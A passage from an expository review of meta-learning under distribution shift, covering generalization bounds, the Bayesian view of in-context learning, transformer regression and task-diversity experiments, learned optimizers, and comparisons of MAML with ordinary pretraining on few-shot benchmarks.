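This result favours scale only if one set of features works well for the whole population of domains, the training domains cover that population, and the new task belongs to it. The proof also needs technical conditions on the features, and Fukuchi and colleagues say that constructing concrete features that meet them is an open problem. Their experiments used a simpler penalty on model complexity, which made several standard meta-learning methods learn new tasks from fewer examples.

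### Bounds with and without a shift

A generalization bound limits how much worse a model can do on new data than it did in training. Liu (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, considers a meta-learner that trains on n tasks with m examples each. If new tasks come from the same population as the training tasks, the expected gap between its error in training and its error on new tasks is at most

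√( 2σ² I / (nm) )

I is the mutual information between the training data and all the learner's parameters, both those shared across tasks and those specific to each task. It measures how much the learner has memorised, while σ reflects how widely the loss varies. The gap is therefore small if the learner has memorised little relative to the nm training examples.

If the new tasks come from a different population, the bound gains a term for the mismatch. For independent tasks and examples it becomes

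√( 2σ² D ) + √( 2σ² I_shared / (nm) ) + √( 2σ² I_task / (nm) )

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between a single training example and a single test example. I_shared concerns what the learner stored about the tasks in general, and the term containing it shrinks as tasks accumulate. I_task is a sum over all n tasks, so adding tasks does not reduce the last term, but adding examples per task does. The first term contains neither n nor m. If examples follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and the test distribution lies a distance Δ from the training one, the term equals σΔ, however many tasks the learner has trained on.

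A learner can still do well when the bound is large, because D counts every difference between the two distributions, including ones that a good model would ignore, such as the brightness of an X-ray. A learner that has found an abstract concept could do far better than the bound guarantees, but the bound can't be used to tell it apart from one that relies on shortcuts.

Liu also considers a learner that trains on a broad range of tasks and then has to do well on a narrow part of that range, which is roughly how people use large pretrained models. In this setting, the number of training tasks that resemble the target matters more than the total. Adding only weakly related tasks barely improves the bound and may worsen it. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by acting and receiving rewards, differences between tasks in how the environment responds and what it rewards accumulate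 at every step, so a small difference can matter a great deal in a long task.

### The Bayesian reading

The coin predictor from the previous section approximated Bayes' rule, and the same reasoning applies to any learner that trains on a population of tasks. The population serves as a prior, which is what the learner expects of the next task before it sees any examples. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, start from the standard result that the posterior mean minimizes expected squared error. The posterior mean is the average of the answers that all possible tasks would give, weighted by how probable each task is given the examples.

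In a simple case, each task is to estimate an unknown mean θ. Across the training tasks, θ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 (N(0, 1)). Each task provides four measurements of θ, each with noise of variance 1. A learner with no experience of other tasks would average the four measurements, with an expected squared error of 0.25.

A learner that has seen many tasks can do better by shrinking the sample average towards zero, because an average far from zero is partly due to noise. The posterior mean here is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 times the sample average. On a task with mean θ, noise contributes 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.16 to its expected squared error, and shrinkage contributes (0.2θ)² = 0.04θ². Over the training population θ² averages 1, so the expected error is 0.20, a fifth less than the plain average's 0.25. On a task with mean 5 it is 1.16, more than four times that of the plain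 average. The learned estimator is better only when 0.04θ² is below 0.09, which means θ is between −1.5 and 1.5. About 13% of the training population lies outside that range, so the learned estimator does worse even on some tasks from the population it was trained on.

More measurements make the mistake smaller, but they do not widen the range of tasks on which the prior helps. With n measurements, the expected error of the learned estimator is (n + θ²)/(n + 1)². For 100 measurements and a mean of 5, this is 0.012, compared with 0.010 for the plain average. The break-even point is √(2 + 1/n), which falls slightly as n grows, from 1.5 with four measurements towards 1.41.

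A more varied set of training tasks widens the range. If the training means had followed N(0, 25) instead, the learner would multiply the sample average by 100/101, about 0.99.

| Expected squared error with four measurements | Plain average | Trained on N(0, 1) | Trained on N(0, 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tasks from N(0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.245 |
| Task with mean 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.245 |
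| Task with mean 5 | 0.25 | 1.16 | 0.248 |
| Task with mean 10 | 0.25 | 4.16 | 0.255 |

Training on varied tasks almost removes the penalty on distant tasks, but it also removes most of the benefit on ordinary ones. In this example, meta-learning gives efficiency or robustness but not much of both, because the tasks share only a rough location. If they also shared ten useful features, as in the earlier example, a learner could gain a lot from those features even with a very broad prior over their weights.

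At the other extreme, suppose there are only two training tasks, with means −1 and 1. The best predictor for that training set always estimates a mean between −1 and 1. On a task with mean 5, its estimate is almost exactly 1 and its squared error is about 16. More measurements do not help, because they only strengthen the evidence for a mean of 1 over a mean of −1.

Engineers who train robots by reinforcement learning also have to choose between narrow and broad priors. In *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) note that meta-learned policies often work only on the exact task distribution they were trained on. They therefore train a population of policies, each for a different amount of shift, and choose among them when the robot faces new tasks. The method worked under a wide range of shifts in simulated robotics problems.

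For a real network, the prior is only part of the problem, because the network may not have learned the ideal predictor. Wakayama and Suzuki split the error of in-context learning into two parts that add up exactly. The posterior variance is the error that even the ideal predictor would make with so few examples. The Bayes gap is the distance between the trained network and the ideal predictor. For a simplified transformer that gives all examples equal attention, they prove that the gap shrinks as the number of training prompts and the length of those prompts grow. (A transformer is the type of network behind current language models.)

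The theory also covers training data that mixes several kinds of task, such as fitting straight lines and fitting curves. The chance of mistaking the kind of task falls exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt, so after a few examples most of the error comes from learning the specific task within that kind. This fits GPT-3's behaviour on trivia, where one example brought over half of the total improvement. The theory assumes that the new prompt comes from the training mixture. If only the inputs shift, the posterior variance depends on the new input distribution, and the Bayes gap can grow in proportion to the size of the shift.

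### Transformers trained on linear regression

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a network can learn a learning procedure from examples of tasks. Each task had 20 hidden weights, and the correct output was the weighted sum of 20 input numbers. Each prompt listed inputs with their outputs and ended with a new input. The 9.5-million-parameter transformer was trained on 32 million prompts, each with newly drawn weights.

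On new tasks, the model came close to least squares, the best method for this problem. Its error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. It could not have done this by recalling old tasks, because even the closest of the 32 million weight vectors from training would have given an error of about 0.2.

A learner whose prior matches its tasks can also beat strong general methods. Garg and colleagues trained another transformer on small random decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. After 100 examples of a new tree, the transformer's error was 0.12. XGBoost, a widely used method for learning trees, had an error of 0.62, or 0.31 when it was given only the sign of each input, which was all that mattered for these trees.

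They then changed the regression model's prompts by multiplying either the hidden weights or the inputs by a constant. The table gives the model's error after 40 examples.

| Multiplied by | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden weights | 0.0012 | 0.0008 | 0.0016 | 0.0278 |
| Inputs | 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.043 | 0.58 |

Both changes affect the size of the correct answers equally, so size can't explain the difference. The Bayesian reading suggests that unusual weights do so little harm because 40 noiseless examples completely determine the 20 weights, so the prior no longer matters. Unusual inputs do more harm because they take the network outside the region where it has learned to imitate least squares, which in Wakayama and Suzuki's terms increases the Bayes gap.

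Other shifts were milder. When the example inputs all came from one region and the final input from another, the error after 40 examples rose from 0.0006 to 0.004. A model that only looked for similar examples would have done much worse. When the inputs varied far more in some directions than in others, the model matched least squares for ten examples and then stopped improving. Larger models usually handled such shifts considerably better, even where their error on ordinary prompts was hardly lower. This suggests that scale improves robustness, at least when training has an unlimited supply of new tasks.

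### How many different tasks are enough

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) limited the number of training tasks. They drew M weight vectors from a normal distribution and reused them throughout training, with new inputs and new noise each time. Each task had eight weights, and a prompt held up to 16 examples. By changing M, they could vary task diversity while keeping the total data fixed at 128 million prompts.

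Two ideal predictors served as yardsticks. The first takes the M training tasks to be the only ones possible and averages their weight vectors, giving more influence to those that fit the examples. It is the larger version of the predictor that knew only the means −1 and 1. The second allows for every weight vector that the normal distribution could produce. It is known as ridge regression, and its estimate of the weights is

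ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X contains the example inputs, y their outputs, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. With a single weight, four inputs equal to 1 and σ² = 1, this is 0.8 times the average output, as in the worked example.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor, doing very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then gave the model more prompts per task without adding tasks. With up to about 16,000 tasks (2¹⁴), the extra data made the model less like ridge regression and worse on new tasks. With about 33,000 (2¹⁵) or more, it brought the model closer to ridge regression. They call the point between these two numbers the "task diversity threshold".

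The result above the threshold is surprising because, at every value of M, a model that behaves like ridge regression has a higher training loss than the first predictor. The model also outperformed a version of the first predictor that spread some probability around each training task, even when the researchers tuned the spread to suit new tasks, so it had not simply blurred its memory of the training tasks. The researchers suspect that something in the training process favours the more general solution, but they did not identify it. A penalty on large weights lowered the threshold but somewhat reduced accuracy.

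The threshold also rose only moderately as tasks became harder, roughly doubling each time the number of weights doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible weight vectors, by contrast, grows exponentially with the number of weights.

More data of the same kind can therefore hurt, and a larger model doesn't solve the problem by itself. A small transformer in the same study had a threshold of only about 2,000 to 4,000 tasks, presumably because it had less capacity to memorise them. Garg and colleagues found that larger models were more robust, but they gave their models new tasks at every step. The two findings are consistent if a larger model needs more varied tasks but also makes better use of them. The exact thresholds matter less, since they vary considerably between experimental settings.

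The experiment is easier than real distribution shift in that the new tasks came from the same normal distribution as the M training tasks. The threshold marks the point at which the model generalizes from a sample of tasks to the population they were drawn from, but the experiment did not test generalization to a shifted population.

### When the population of tasks changes

Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, take that step. Let π(θ*) be the probability density that the training distribution assigns to the new task θ*. For an ideal Bayesian learner that has seen T examples, they prove that the remaining uncertainty about the task is at most about

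(constant / T) × ln(1/π(θ*))

Tasks that were rare in training therefore take more examples to identify. For a normal distribution, doubling the distance from the centre quadruples ln(1/π). For Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values much more often, doubling the distance adds only about 2.8. If the training distribution rules out the new task, the error may persist however many examples the learner sees, as with the predictor trained on means −1 and 1.

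Azizian and Hasan confirmed the main prediction by training transformers on regression tasks from distributions with the same variance but heavier or lighter tails. Training on the normal distribution gave the lowest error on test tasks near the centre of the training tasks, while training on heavy-tailed distributions worked better for those far away. This advantage disappeared with few training tasks, because a heavy-tailed population takes more tasks to learn. Learning sequences in which the distant past affects the present also took more tasks. For one strongly dependent type, the error tripled when the number of training tasks fell from 5,000 to 500, while for a weakly dependent type it barely changed.

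Rare and unusual tasks in the training data thus help protect against distribution shift, but they are worth including only if there are enough training tasks overall. Azizian and Hasan relate their theory to experiments by Yadlowsky and colleagues (2023), whose transformers failed on functions outside the classes they had trained on. They also cite Goddard and colleagues (2025) and Kwon and colleagues (2025), who found that in-context learning extrapolates to unfamiliar tasks only to a limited extent.

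A simple adjustment after training can recover some of the loss. A transformer's attention mechanism scores each example in the prompt and turns the scores into weights, and a number called the attention temperature controls how strongly the weights favour the highest scores. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, show that in a simplified transformer doing linear regression, the error depends on the temperature τ as

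a/τ² − b/τ + c

so the best temperature is 2a/b. The values of a and b depend on the inputs, tasks and noise at test time, which means that the right setting changes with the shift. Adjusting the temperature also helped two pretrained language models, GPT-2 and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, to answer questions when the examples in the prompt were noisy. The method does require some information about the new setting, and it changes only how the model weighs its examples. It cannot supply a rule that the model never learned.

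### How far the regression results carry over

In these experiments researchers decide what a task is, how many there are and what they share, but they cannot do this for the text that language models train on. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide such text into tasks or measure their diversity, so there is no way to tell whether a given language model was trained above or below a threshold of task diversity. Garg and colleagues also left open how far large language models learn from examples the way their small transformer did.

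Regression tasks also contain little that resembles an abstract concept. They differ only in their numbers, and nothing in them corresponds to the metal token in an X-ray or to "inside" in two puzzles that look nothing alike. A transformer that fits new weight vectors has gone beyond memorising and learned a general procedure, but the experiments do not test whether it could recognise the same relation in a different form, or whether it would use that relation over a shortcut that worked equally well in training.

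The results also don't show whether meta-learning is better than ordinary pretraining. The transformers learned by predicting the next output in a long sequence, much as language models do, and the theory applies to any training that covers many tasks. It supports training on diverse tasks, whether they come from designed episodes or a large collection of text. This is the first version of the view that scale is enough, with the condition that a larger dataset must also bring new kinds of tasks.

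### Learned optimizers and classical ones

Numerical optimization is a less artificial test. In black-box optimization, a program looks for the input that minimizes a function and can learn about the function only by trying inputs. Engineers use it to plan drone flights or tune machine-learning models. Well-established classical optimizers follow fixed rules that people designed, whereas a learned optimizer trains on many such problems and learns a policy for guiding the search.

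*MetaBox-v2* (Ma, Gong and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 learned optimizers with five classical ones. The learned optimizers were trained on eight standard test functions with ten variables each. A learned optimizer came first on 14 of 16 held-out functions from the same collection, often by a large margin. However, the learned group had three times as many entries, which gave it more chances to come first. Nine of the 15 learned optimizers had a worse average rank than differential evolution, a classical method from 1997.

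Ma and colleagues then ran the same optimizers on noisy functions with 30 variables, protein docking, drone path planning and the tuning of machine-learning models. Classical methods such as differential evolution performed reliably across these problems, while nearly all the learned optimizers did well on some and badly on others. One learned optimizer that was among the best on the familiar functions did poorly on protein docking. They conclude that researchers in the field have overestimated their methods by testing them too narrowly.

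*MetaBox* (2023), the first version of the same benchmark, led to the opposite conclusion. In its experiments, classical methods performed better overall, but their performance dropped more when they were applied to other kinds of problems, and learned methods seemed more robust. The later study probably deserves more weight because it covers more methods and a wider range of problems.

A measure of robustness can mislead because an optimizer that already performs poorly has little performance to lose. Ma and colleagues calculated how much each learned optimizer's performance changed between its training problems and other problems. The two that scored best on this measure ranked 16th and 19th out of 20 on the familiar functions.

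Some learned policies do transfer. Ma and colleagues used optimizers trained on functions with ten variables to set the weights of neural networks that control a simulated walking robot, a task with 4,328 to 6,440 variables. A transformer-based policy matched or beat advanced classical methods, while two policies based on simpler networks deteriorated sharply. In *Meta-Black-Box Optimization Can Do Search Guidance for Expensive Constrained Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026), policies trained on one collection of problems with eight variables generally did better than the alternatives on a different collection with ten, a much smaller change of scale than in the robot experiment.

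Another approach is to let the learned part choose among classical methods. van der Schelling, Toshniwal and Bessa (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning to Choose Optimizers*, trained a policy that repeatedly decides which of four established optimizers to run next and for how long. They tested it on three collections of problems it had not trained on. It outperformed all four optimizers on one collection. On the other two, where a good choice could gain little, it did no better than picking optimizers at random, which still came close to the best single optimizer. A wrong choice does less harm here because every option is a sound method. However, adding a fifth optimizer would mean retraining the policy from scratch.

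## Experiments comparing meta-learning with ordinary pretraining

The debate over whether meta-learning beats ordinary training has mostly been about few-shot image classification. The ordinary baseline is a pretrained network, frozen except for a new last layer fitted to each new task. Early results favoured meta-learning, but most of its lead disappeared after researchers improved the baseline and made the tests harder.

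### The early lead

The standard test was miniImageNet, which has 100 classes of 600 small photographs each, with 64 classes for training and 20 for testing. A test task usually involves five new classes, so random guessing gives 20% accuracy. With five labelled photographs per class, the published accuracies were 68.2% for prototypical networks, 63.2% for MAML and 51.0% for the baseline.

In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, Chen, Liu and colleagues reran these methods under the same conditions. They noticed that earlier researchers had trained the baseline without data augmentation, the routine practice of randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring the training images. With augmentation, the baseline reached 62.5%, while MAML scored 62.7% in the same code, so MAML's lead shrank from 12 points to 0.2. With only one photograph per class, its lead shrank less, from 7.0 points to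 4.4.

Deeper networks narrowed the differences further. On a collection of 200 bird species, with one photograph per class, the accuracies of six methods ranged from 47% to 62% with a four-layer network and from 67% to 73% with a 34-layer one. The prototypical network and the baseline gained the most, more than 20 points each. On miniImageNet, with five photographs per class and an 18-layer network, the baseline beat MAML by more than eight points.

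### From everyday objects to birds

These tests drew the new classes from the same dataset as the training classes. Chen and colleagues therefore also took networks trained on miniImageNet's mostly everyday categories and tested them on bird species. The table gives accuracy for 18-layer networks with five photographs per class. The last column shows the same methods' accuracy on birds after training on other bird species.

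| Method | miniImageNet to new miniImageNet classes | miniImageNet to birds | Birds to new birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining with a new last layer | 74.3% | 65.6% | 82.9% |
| Prototypical network | 73.7% | 62.0% | 86.6% |
| MAML | 65.7% | 51.3% | 83.5% |

All three methods were less accurate on birds than on new classes from miniImageNet. The baseline lost 9 points, the prototypical network 12 and MAML 14. The meta-learned models were less robust to this shift than the baseline, even allowing for their accuracy on familiar data.

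Chen and colleagues thought the meta-learners did worse because they had been trained to adapt only to tasks from one dataset, whereas the baseline fits a new classifier to each new task. To check this, they ran MAML for 100 gradient steps on the new task instead of a few. Its accuracy rose considerably, especially on bird images, so much of its deficit came from adapting too little.

Changing the task format can also affect performance. After training on five-class episodes, the prototypical network scored 45.0% on tasks with 20 miniImageNet classes, six points below the baseline variant that compares directions in the embedding and three points above the plain baseline.

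In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, however, meta-learning beat the baseline. They trained four-layer networks on handwritten characters from non-Latin alphabets and tested them on Latin letters and digits. With one example per class, the four meta-learning methods scored between 70% and 76%, while the baseline scored 64%. With five examples, the gap fell to between one and three points. Chen and colleagues attributed the baseline's lower scores to the lack of data augmentation, which they said made it overfit its training characters. Even so, training across tasks helped under a real distribution shift, especially when examples were scarce.

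### Ten datasets instead of two

A single pair of datasets may be unrepresentative. *Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) combines ten, including drawings, fungi, aircraft and textures. Its tasks have up to 50 classes, with varying numbers of examples per class. Two datasets are held out of training, one of traffic signs and one of everyday objects cut from larger scenes (MSCOCO). The researchers trained each method either on only ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, or on all eight datasets that were not held out.

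Their best method overall was Proto-MAML, which runs MAML with a last layer that starts out as a prototype classifier. But the two held-out datasets gave opposite verdicts:

| Test data | Training data | Fine-tuned baseline | Prototypical network | First-order MAML | Proto-MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | ImageNet | 66.8% | 47.1% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Traffic signs | Eight datasets | 66.7% | 46.5% | 42.9% | 52.4% |
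| Everyday objects | ImageNet | 34.9% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 43.7% |
| Everyday objects | Eight datasets | 35.2% | 39.9% | 29.4% | 41.7% |

A likely reason is that everyday objects resemble ImageNet's classes, so a method that reuses ImageNet features does well on them, while traffic signs require more adaptation. The baseline also gained more from additional examples than the prototype methods did.

The table also shows that more varied training data helped mainly where it supplied something that the test required and ImageNet lacked. Training on eight datasets instead of one raised only two of the four methods' scores on either held-out dataset, and one of those gains was 0.3 points. The extra data did help every method on new classes from three of the added datasets (handwritten characters, drawings and aircraft), whose images differ a good deal from ImageNet's. On handwritten characters, Proto-MAML's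 accuracy rose from 63% to 83%. But there was no consistent gain on birds, textures, fungi or flowers, even though the training data included other classes from those datasets.

Triantafillou and colleagues also ran an experiment to separate the effect of learning across tasks from the effect of how a model adapts. They tested the prototype classifier and two others on features learned from few-shot episodes and on features from ordinary training. The episodic features were usually slightly better after training on ImageNet alone, but this advantage often vanished after training on all the datasets, and sometimes the ordinary features were better. Supporters of meta-learning would have expected the advantage to grow, since the larger collection offers more varied tasks to learn from.

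### What changes when MAML adapts

MAML is meant to find weights from which a network can quickly learn a new task. The last layer has to change with each task, because output 1 may stand for "dog" in one and "airplane" in the next. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, asked whether the earlier layers, which compute the features, change as well.

"Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?" trained networks with MAML and then froze the earlier layers during testing. On miniImageNet, freezing lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. The paper also compared each layer's activity before and after adaptation, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The feature layers scored above 0.9 and the last layer below 0.5. This pattern had already appeared a third of the way through training.

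Next they removed the inner loop from all the feature layers during training too, and called the result ANIL, for "almost no inner loop". It scored 46.7% and 61.5% on the same two tests, and each training step ran 1.7 times as fast. When they discarded the last layer after training and classified by similarity to the labelled examples, with no gradient steps, the scores were 48.0% and 62.2%.

On these benchmarks, then, MAML mostly trains features, as pretraining does. This helps explain the result on birds. If the features hardly change on a new task, MAML can do well only where its old features still apply. *Meta-ticket* (2022) discusses a variant called BOIL, which adapts the feature layers but not the last one, the opposite of ANIL. BOIL beat both MAML and ANIL when the test tasks came from other datasets. Reusing features may therefore work well on familiar tasks but poorly under distribution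 shift.

Raghu and colleagues found an advantage for learning across tasks. They trained the same four-layer network with MAML and with ordinary classification, and scored the features by the same similarity rule. With one example per class, accuracy was 48.4% for MAML features, 39.7% for classification features, and 32.9% for random, untrained features.

### Better features from ordinary training

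Tian and colleagues then built the pretraining baseline more carefully. Their four-layer network reached 55.3% on the test where Raghu and colleagues' ordinary pretrained network had scored 39.7%. The networks differed in width, and Tian and colleagues fitted a linear classifier, whereas Raghu and colleagues compared similarities. Still, the 15.6-point difference between these two versions of ordinary pretraining is larger than the gap either team found between pretraining and MAML.

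With a 12-layer network, the simple baseline performed about as well as MetaOptNet, one of the strongest meta-learners of the time, on the easier benchmarks and better than it on the harder ones. The table compares the two methods on the same type of network.

| Accuracy with one / five examples per class | MetaOptNet | Pretraining with a new last layer | The same, with self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
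| miniImageNet | 62.6% / 78.6% | 62.0% / 79.6% | 64.8% / 82.1% |
| tieredImageNet | 66.0% / 81.6% | 69.7% / 84.4% | 71.5% / 86.0% |
| CIFAR-FS | 72.6% / 84.3% | 71.5% / 86.0% | 73.9% / 86.9% |
| FC100 | 41.1% / 55.5% | 42.6% / 59.1% | 44.6% / 60.9% |

tieredImageNet and FC100 are harder because their test classes belong to different broad categories from the training classes. Self-distillation means training a second network of the same design to match the first one's output probabilities as well as the correct labels. It put pretraining ahead everywhere, but a meta-learner might have gained from a similar refinement.

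Tian and colleagues then trained an 18-layer network on ImageNet alone and tested it on Meta-Dataset. It averaged 68.0% across the ten datasets, while the best earlier score on each dataset, taken from seven methods and three types of network, averaged 60.9%. The new network scored higher on nine of the ten datasets, including both held-out ones. The exception was aircraft, where the best earlier score came from Triantafillou and colleagues' own fine-tuned baseline, not a meta-learner.

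This margin is weak evidence that one approach is better, because training details evidently mattered far more than the choice between pretraining and meta-learning. Averaged over the ten datasets, Triantafillou and colleagues' baseline scored 57.0% and their Proto-MAML 57.5%, while Tian and colleagues used much the same recipe as that baseline and scored 11 points higher than it did. Triantafillou and colleagues also found that MAML's scores improved significantly with a larger inner step. *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2019) found simple fine-tuning as good as or better than existing methods, but warned that the literature often compares methods on different networks and that the benchmark results deserve "a grain of salt".

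One large classification problem teaches better features than thousands of small ones, apparently because it is harder. Tian and colleagues trained a shared network with a separate output layer for each small problem, and it scored 58.5% on miniImageNet, compared with 62.0% when a single output layer had to tell all 64 classes apart. Snell and colleagues noticed the same effect when they put 20 classes in each training episode instead of five.

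Merging tasks into one training set works only when the tasks don't contradict one another. Images can be merged because a photograph of a dog shows a dog in every task. But different sine waves give different outputs for the same input, so a network trained on them together learns only their average. Tian and colleagues therefore said that their results did not count against meta-learning in general, and that MAML might still be preferable in reinforcement learning.

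### Does task diversity decide the winner?

Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, thought that earlier comparisons had been unfair to meta-learning, and that the better method might depend on how varied the tasks are. They compared MAML with pretraining followed by fitting a new last layer on 21 benchmarks. In each comparison, they gave both methods the same architecture and optimizer and trained both until the loss stopped falling.

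To measure task diversity, they gave each task a numerical fingerprint. They took a fixed network that already recognised ImageNet photographs, fitted its last layer to the task, and recorded how strongly its predictions depended on each weight. Two tasks that depend on the same weights have similar fingerprints. The diversity coefficient of a benchmark is the average distance between the fingerprints v₁ and v₂ of two random tasks:

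diversity = average of [1 − cos(v₁, v₂)]

The diversity values ranged from 0.106 to 0.188, and Miranda and colleagues set the boundary between low and high at 0.146, roughly the average. The low group consisted mostly of individual image datasets. The high group contained handwritten characters, Meta-Dataset and several unions of two to five datasets.

The researchers measured the difference between the methods with Cohen's d, the gap in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation across tasks. Negative values favour MAML. By convention, a magnitude of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. On birds, for instance, full MAML beat pretraining by 7.2 points and the standard deviation was about 7 points, so d was about −1.

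On average, pretraining won by 0.09 in the low-diversity group and MAML won by 0.105 in the high-diversity group. Both figures are below the threshold for a small effect. They also conceal large differences between datasets, as these results for MAML with ten inner steps show:

| Benchmark | Diversity | Pretraining | MAML | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.110 | 57.6% | 66.7% | −0.91 |
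| miniImageNet | 0.119 | 72.1% | 73.2% | −0.13 |
| Birds | 0.120 | 78.5% | 85.7% | −1.04 |
| Abstract art | 0.128 | 73.4% | 66.5% | +0.79 |
| Textures | 0.129 | 60.0% | 51.9% | +1.02 |
| Flowers | 0.138 | 92.1% | 89.9% | +0.47 |
| Union of five datasets | 0.170 | 71.3% | 76.6% | −0.31 |

The low-diversity average is close to zero because large wins for each method cancel out. Diversity doesn't explain which method wins within this group. If anything, the trend runs against the hypothesis, since MAML won on the three least diverse benchmarks and pretraining did better on five of the six most diverse ones. There is no obvious alternative explanation either. Aircraft and birds both require fine distinctions between similar classes, but so do flowers.

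The result for the high-diversity group depends partly on the rule for calling two methods different. Miranda and colleagues do so when d, the accuracy gap divided by the standard deviation, exceeds 0.01 divided by the same standard deviation. The standard deviation cancels, so two methods count as different whenever their accuracies differ by more than one percentage point. The rule doesn't account for uncertainty, which was about two points either way on several of these benchmarks. On one union of four datasets, pretraining scored 75.6%, while MAML scored 74.5% with five inner steps and 77.9% with ten, which the rule counts as one win for pretraining and one for MAML.

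Under this rule, MAML won 18 of the 42 high-diversity comparisons, pretraining won 6, and 18 showed no difference. The average of 0.105 covers only the 24 comparisons that either method won. Averaging all 42 effect sizes in their tables gives about 0.03 in MAML's favour. Part of the change comes from handwritten characters, where both methods scored around 99% and full MAML trailed by less than one point. Scores that high vary so little that even a tiny gap produces a d of about 0.5. When Miranda and colleagues recounted five of the unions with confidence intervals, eight of ten comparisons showed no difference, and MAML won the other two, both from the same union.

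The study by Miranda and colleagues refutes the claim that pretraining always wins. With the same network and optimizer, MAML led by seven to nine points on birds and aircraft, a margin too large to dismiss. The evidence that diversity explains this lead is weak. MAML's wins also do not show that it is more robust, because the study left out cross-domain learning and drew its test classes from the same datasets as its training classes. In a separate experiment, the researchers applied MAML to the language model GPT-2, with the first half of each passage as support examples and the second half as queries, and found no difference from ordinary training.

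### Earthquake signals, simulated and real

Myren and colleagues, from Los Alamos National Laboratory and Virginia Tech, built distribution shift into their experiment. Their models had to decide whether a five-second recording of ground motion contained a seismic event or only noise. They simulated 243 tasks, one for each combination of five settings with three levels each, such as the number of rock layers and the shape of the initial shock. Each task had 420 recordings, half of them with a faint simulated signal in real noise.

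To make sure the test tasks differed from the training tasks, the researchers trained a separate network on each task and measured how similar the networks' internal representations were. They then grouped the tasks by similarity, set aside a cluster of 102 for testing and trained on the other 141. A second test used 35 tasks made from real earthquake recordings, and these differed even more from the training tasks.

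The experiment compared Reptile and first-order MAML with ordinary training on the pooled data. Networks trained by each of the three methods were then fine-tuned on 1 to 50 labelled examples per class from a new task. There were four network sizes, with 389, 3,921, 24,593 and 274,017 weights, and 2,400 trained models in total, including repeats.

On the real recordings, the meta-learned models matched or outperformed ordinarily trained ones in most conditions. Their advantage was clearest when training or fine-tuning data were scarce. They also reached that performance in fewer steps and were less prone to overfitting if fine-tuning went on too long. Results on the simulated test tasks were more mixed, and ordinary training caught up with or overtook meta-learning as the network and the training set grew. Neither Reptile nor first-order MAML was consistently better.

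The scoring may understate the practical advantage of meta-learning. Myren and colleagues scored each model by its best accuracy during 20 rounds of fine-tuning. Someone with only five labelled recordings has no spare data for finding that point, and stopping at the wrong time reduces accuracy more for an ordinarily trained model, because its accuracy tends to peak and then fall.

With plenty of training data, however, a model trained from scratch on each real task beat both the pretrained and meta-learned models. The comparison isn't fair to a model with five labelled examples per class, because the model trained from scratch had up to 150 from the new task. But the pretrained and meta-learned models also seemed to become less flexible as training data increased. They adapted efficiently to tasks like the old ones but needed more examples for distant ones, much like a model with a strong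 prior.

Myren and colleagues also tested diversity directly. In half of their meta-learning runs, they sampled training tasks so that each branch of the similarity tree appeared equally often, which reduced the repetition of near-identical tasks. This shifted training away from tasks like the simulated test tasks, where results got worse, and towards tasks like the real recordings, where results improved. Diversity helped when it brought in relevant tasks. The gains on characters, drawings and aircraft in Meta-Dataset fit this pattern, and Liu's bound, which depends on how many training tasks resemble the target, predicts it.

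### Computation and adaptation

Myren and colleagues matched the amount of training data closely, and Miranda and colleagues matched architecture and optimizer, but both teams trained each model until it stopped improving rather than giving the methods equal computation. Chen and colleagues used fixed schedules that are hard to compare, with 400 passes through the data for the baseline and 40,000 to 60,000 episodes for the meta-learners. MAML's inner loop adds computation to each training step, so a comparison with equal computation would probably favour pretraining more than these experiments do.

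The methods also differ in how they adapt to a new task. Miranda and colleagues fitted the pretrained network's last layer thoroughly, while MAML took five or ten gradient steps. On miniImageNet, full MAML was less accurate than pretraining when it took five steps and more accurate when it took ten. A difference in accuracy may therefore reflect the adaptation procedure as much as what the network learned beforehand. Triantafillou and colleagues compared features under the same classifier, which avoids this problem, and they found the smallest benefit from training across tasks.

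## Experiments on unseen domains

In the experiments so far, every model received at least a few labelled examples of the new task. In domain generalization the model receives none, so training has to prepare it for conditions it hasn't seen. The survey *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024) explains that meta-learning methods for this problem transfer knowledge across domains instead of tasks.

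### Rehearsing the shift during training

Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Generalize*, proposed to rehearse that change. Their method, meta-learning for domain generalization (MLDG), splits the training domains into two groups at every training step. Let F(θ) be the average loss on the first group and G(θ) the average loss on the second. The method takes a gradient step on the first group and checks how well the resulting weights do on the second. It then adjusts the original weights to make both losses small:

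minimize F(θ) + β G(θ − α∇F(θ))

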